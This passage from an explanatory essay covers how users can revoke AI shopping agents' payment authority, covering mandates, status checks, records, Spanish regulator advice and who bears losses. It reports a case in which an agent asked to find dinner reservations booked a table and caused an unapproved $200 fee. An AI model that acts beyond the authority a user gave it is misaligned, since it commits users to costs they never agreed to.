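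Letting shops check a mandate's status closes most of the remaining gap. Just before accepting the order for the paint, the hardware shop would check with the payment service that the mandate was still valid. If shops may reuse an answer for ten minutes, they could keep accepting a mandate for up to ten minutes after it is revoked. The parties also have to decide what happens when the service is down. Shops could accept a €15 grocery order anyway but hold an order for a €900 bike.

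The parties also need a record of when each of them received notice. For the paint order, it should show when the user removed the shop, when the agent's maker, the payment service and the shop each received the change, and when the shop accepted the order. European law already requires something similar for lost and stolen cards. If a customer asks within 18 months of reporting a loss, the bank must give them the means to prove that they reported it.

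Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses two linked mandates, one for what the agent buys and one for the payment, according to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. Each has a receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. Eco, a payments company, explains that a user who won't be present for the purchase signs an "open" mandate that sets constraints. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for the particular purchase, and the other parties check it against those constraints. Eco also says AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

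Checking a purchase against the user's constraints can't alone reveal that the user has since changed them. *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards body BIAN, criticises an earlier version (0.1) of Google's protocol for providing no way to revoke an agent's authority while it is running. Removing an agent from the approved list required a manual update that had to reach every payment processor. BIAN was promoting its own protocol as the remedy.

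Card networks give agents short-lived authority in some products, including through the single-purchase tokens in ChatGPT Wallet. If OpenAI lets users approve purchases in advance, they will need a way to revoke that broader authority.

Better records within each company might not be enough. Luitel points out in Fortune that the retailer, the agent's maker and the payment service can all hold accurate records of a disputed purchase without any of them linking the charge to the task the user set. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users under documented, limited and revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the American standards institute to identify or develop technical standards for verifying that authority. But according to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require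 a chain of evidence across the companies' systems.

### Official advice to users

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued ten recommendations for users of AI agents in October 2026. *Asistentes y agentes de IA* advises people to give an agent the least access it needs and to avoid "always allow" unless they really need it and understand what it covers. It also recommends that they review what they have connected periodically, and again whenever the agent or a connected app gains new functions. It warns that stating limits in an instruction helps guide the agent but doesn't replace permissions and confirmations.

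The tenth recommendation in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) is to learn how to stop the agent and revoke its access before the need arises. The AEPD also thinks providers should offer an immediate stop and a history of what the agent has done. The advice is sensible, but several of the recommendations depend on users remembering to do something, and pension savers and programmers often don't.

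The AEPD tells users that they may be responsible for actions they have allowed their agent to take. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), written for organisations rather than households, lists shifting all responsibility onto the user as a threat. The two positions are compatible if users are responsible for their choices and companies for their systems' errors, but it can be hard to tell whether an action resulted from a user's choice or a system's error.

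### Who pays when an agent misreads its instructions?

In another press report that Vogel repeats, the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. The restaurant may have done nothing wrong, and an agent can make this kind of mistake without exceeding any spending cap.

With a human assistant, much would depend on whether the misunderstanding was reasonable. If Yeh's request could fairly have meant "book a table", the assistant would have had authority and Yeh would bear the fee. If not, Yeh might still owe the restaurant the fee because of apparent authority, but could try to recover it from the assistant.

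No rule settles who bears the loss when AI agents are involved, according to Wagman. It could fall on the user who gave an unclear instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant whose own agent obtained better terms, the platform that ranked the options or the payment provider. PayPal says Google's protocol places accountability on real-world parties "such as the user, merchant or the issuer", rather than on the agent. This leaves open how those parties should divide the loss, and PayPal's examples don't include the agent's maker.

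Wagman suggests assigning liability in advance to whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. She compares this with the introduction of chip cards, when the card industry made whoever had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave companies a strong reason to upgrade. She doubts that private standards will settle liability for agents as easily, because each company involved would prefer that another bear the loss.

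The agent's maker will often be the party that can most easily prevent misread instructions. It can test how its agent interprets "find" and "book" in thousands of requests, whereas Yeh could only have worded one request more carefully. But if makers had to pay for every misunderstanding, people who write careful instructions would subsidise those who don't. Makers might also protect themselves by asking for approval at every step. Professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that these requests would protect users less than makers.

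By the same test, the household should fairly clearly bear the cost of paint ordered before it asked for the change. After that, the maker should bear the cost until it has stopped the agent and told the shop, and the shop should pay for any order it accepts after being told, so that each pays for the delay it could have shortened. European rules on stolen cards work roughly this way. Unless they acted fraudulently, customers may have to bear up to €50 of the losses from before they report the theft and none of the losses afterwards. Gross negligence removes the €50 limit on the earlier losses. A household might order paint and then falsely claim it had already removed the shop, which is another reason to keep a record of the times.

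### Stopping an agent and changing its terms

A user's right to stop an agent doesn't include a right to impose any new terms on it. Under agency law, either the principal or the agent can end the relationship alone, but creating it requires the agent's consent. Banks and customers likewise agree on a card's spending limit, so a customer can't raise it alone. If the household wants to raise its cap from €200 to €5,000, the payment service would take on more risk and could reasonably insist on a day's wait.

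A user should be able to stop an agent immediately, without paying a fee, giving an explanation or getting consent from anyone the agent deals with. Removing one seller from those the agent may buy from withdraws part of its authority, so it should be just as easy.

Stopping the agent prevents new commitments but doesn't cancel existing ones. The household still owes €40 for the lamp and may have to repay the supermarket's discount. A sudden stop can also leave a task half finished, for instance if the agent has cancelled the household's internet contract but not yet signed a new one. The product should stop the agent first, then show the user what is unfinished and let them decide whether to complete it.
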